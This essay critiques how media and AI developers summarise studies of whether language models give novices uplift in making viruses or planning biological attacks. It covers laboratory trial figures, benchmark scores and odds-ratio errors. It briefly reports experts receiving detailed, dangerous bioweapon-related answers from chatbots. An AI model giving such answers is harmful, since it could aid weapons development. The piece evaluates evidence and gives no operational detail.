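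Some readers took the trial mainly as reassurance. Torres thinks the findings should temper concern about people with no scientific background. Torres's co-author Luca Righetti told Hindustan Times that people should not dismiss the fact that some novices managed to make a virus at all. These views are compatible, because Torres is talking about how much LLMs helped, while Righetti is talking about how many novices succeeded with or without them. In the trial by Hong and colleagues, 23 of 153 novices completed the virus task, 9 of them with only the internet. "No uplift" describes the small gap between the groups and leaves out this total. The virus was harmless and Active Site supplied the laboratory, so the total is not an estimate of how many people could make a weapon.

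### When readers find more danger than a study did

Some summaries make the results sound more alarming than they were. In October 2023 RAND published a preliminary report on its planning exercise, which warned that guidance from LLMs "could assist" people in planning and carrying out a biological attack. Fast Company Middle East kept the main caveat, quoting RAND's statement that it "remains an open question" whether existing LLMs posed a threat beyond information already online. TechRound, retelling an article in *The Guardian*, opened by saying that LLMs "can give effective advice" on disguising the purpose of buying dangerous bacteria. "Effective" implies that the advice works, which a study of what LLMs write cannot establish. Later in the article, TechRound quoted the original "could" and noted that the models had not produced explicit instructions for making weapons.

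Developers' own wording can lead readers to a mistake similar to changing "could" to "can". Anthropic wrote that it could not rule out a dangerous level of help from Claude Opus 4, and a reader might take this to mean that the model can give such help. The laboratory trial shows why that does not follow. Its 95 percent interval for completing the core tasks runs from 0.24 to 2.62 times the internet group's success rate, so the trial can rule out neither that LLMs double the rate nor that they halve it. Both cannot be true, so failing to rule out an effect does not show that it exists.

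Hindustan Times handled this wording well. It wrote that OpenAI, Anthropic and Google "could no longer rule out" their models helping people with little scientific background to develop biological weapons, and it called the new protections precautionary. It merged the companies' different reasons, but it did not imply that anyone had shown the models could do this.

Benchmark results are also easy to turn into claims about people. Scale Labs introduces the computer study by Zhang and colleagues by claiming that a person with an LLM can sometimes approximate years of biology study "in hours". The evidence is that novices with LLMs outscored experts on several sets of problems. Years of study also teach a biologist to grow cells, notice contamination and decide what to try next, and the problems tested none of these skills. After making the claim, Scale Labs acknowledges that people would still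 have to turn knowledge into action.

Hindustan Times compared the same novices with experts on the Virology Capabilities Test, where the novices scored 28 percent with LLMs and virologists averaged 22 percent. Measuring uplift instead requires the score of novices with only the internet, which was about 5 percent and which the feature omits. The newspaper did avoid the larger mistake of treating test scores as proof of practical ability, because it went straight on to the laboratory trial and told readers that models still had some way to go as real-world assistants.

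A blog post called *Novice Uplift?* criticises another writer's coverage of the computer study for leading with a "4.16×" improvement in accuracy. It points out that accuracy rose only from 5 to 17 percent and that all the work took place on computers. Both objections are sound, but the post repeats a mistake that began in the paper's abstract by treating 4.16, an odds ratio, as an improvement in accuracy.

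The post's conclusion that the novices' "absolute competence remains low" fits the average better than some of the individual tasks. In one programming task about DNA fragments, novices with LLMs had a mean score of 0.778, compared with 0.167 for those without. An overall average can hide strong results like this one, and a headline about cell culture can hide the tasks on which novices did badly.

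Experts and AI companies have had a similar dispute over alarming transcripts. SFist's *Scientists Say AI Chatbots Gave Them Advice on Creating Biological Weapons* (2026) summarises a *New York Times* story in which biosecurity experts described detailed and dangerous answers from several chatbots. David Relman, a microbiologist at Stanford, said one of the chatbots was answering questions he "hadn't thought to ask". Google, OpenAI and Anthropic replied that the answers reflected public information and did not enable real-world harm.

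The transcripts and the companies' reply don't establish how much a chatbot would help. The transcripts show what a model wrote for an expert, but not what a novice could do with it. The companies' claim about uplift over the internet would need support from a comparison of people with and without the model. Relman's observation is relevant to one explanation for the laboratory result, that novices did not know what to ask, because a model that offers the missing steps unprompted would make this less of an obstacle. But Relman could judge whether the answers were right, which a novice might not be able to do. SFist includes the experts' caveat that an attack would still require significant expertise, but doesn't identify the models. Relman also said that the company added safeguards after his test, which he considered insufficient, so the product on sale differed somewhat from the one he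 had tested.

### The missing experiment on readers

Nobody appears to have tested whether readers of AI biosecurity findings remember the conditions attached to them, such as the model's date or the task stage tested. The closest experiments examine how people interpret confidence intervals. It is therefore unknown whether "mid-2025" in a title changes what a policymaker believes a year later, or whether readers notice the date but still apply the result to new models.

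In a simple test, researchers could randomly assign readers to see either "LLMs give novices no meaningful uplift" or the same finding with its models, users, task and upper limit stated. A week later, they could ask both groups whether the finding applies to a model released since the study. With about 170 people per group, the test would have an 80 percent chance of detecting a difference if 50 percent of the first group and 65 percent of the second answered correctly.

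The researchers could also ask each reader to write a one-sentence summary, then question a new person who had seen only that summary. This would imitate how a report becomes a press release and then a news article. If readers understood the conditions on a finding but left them out of their summaries, authors would learn that the conditions are lost when people rewrite the finding, not because they misunderstand it.
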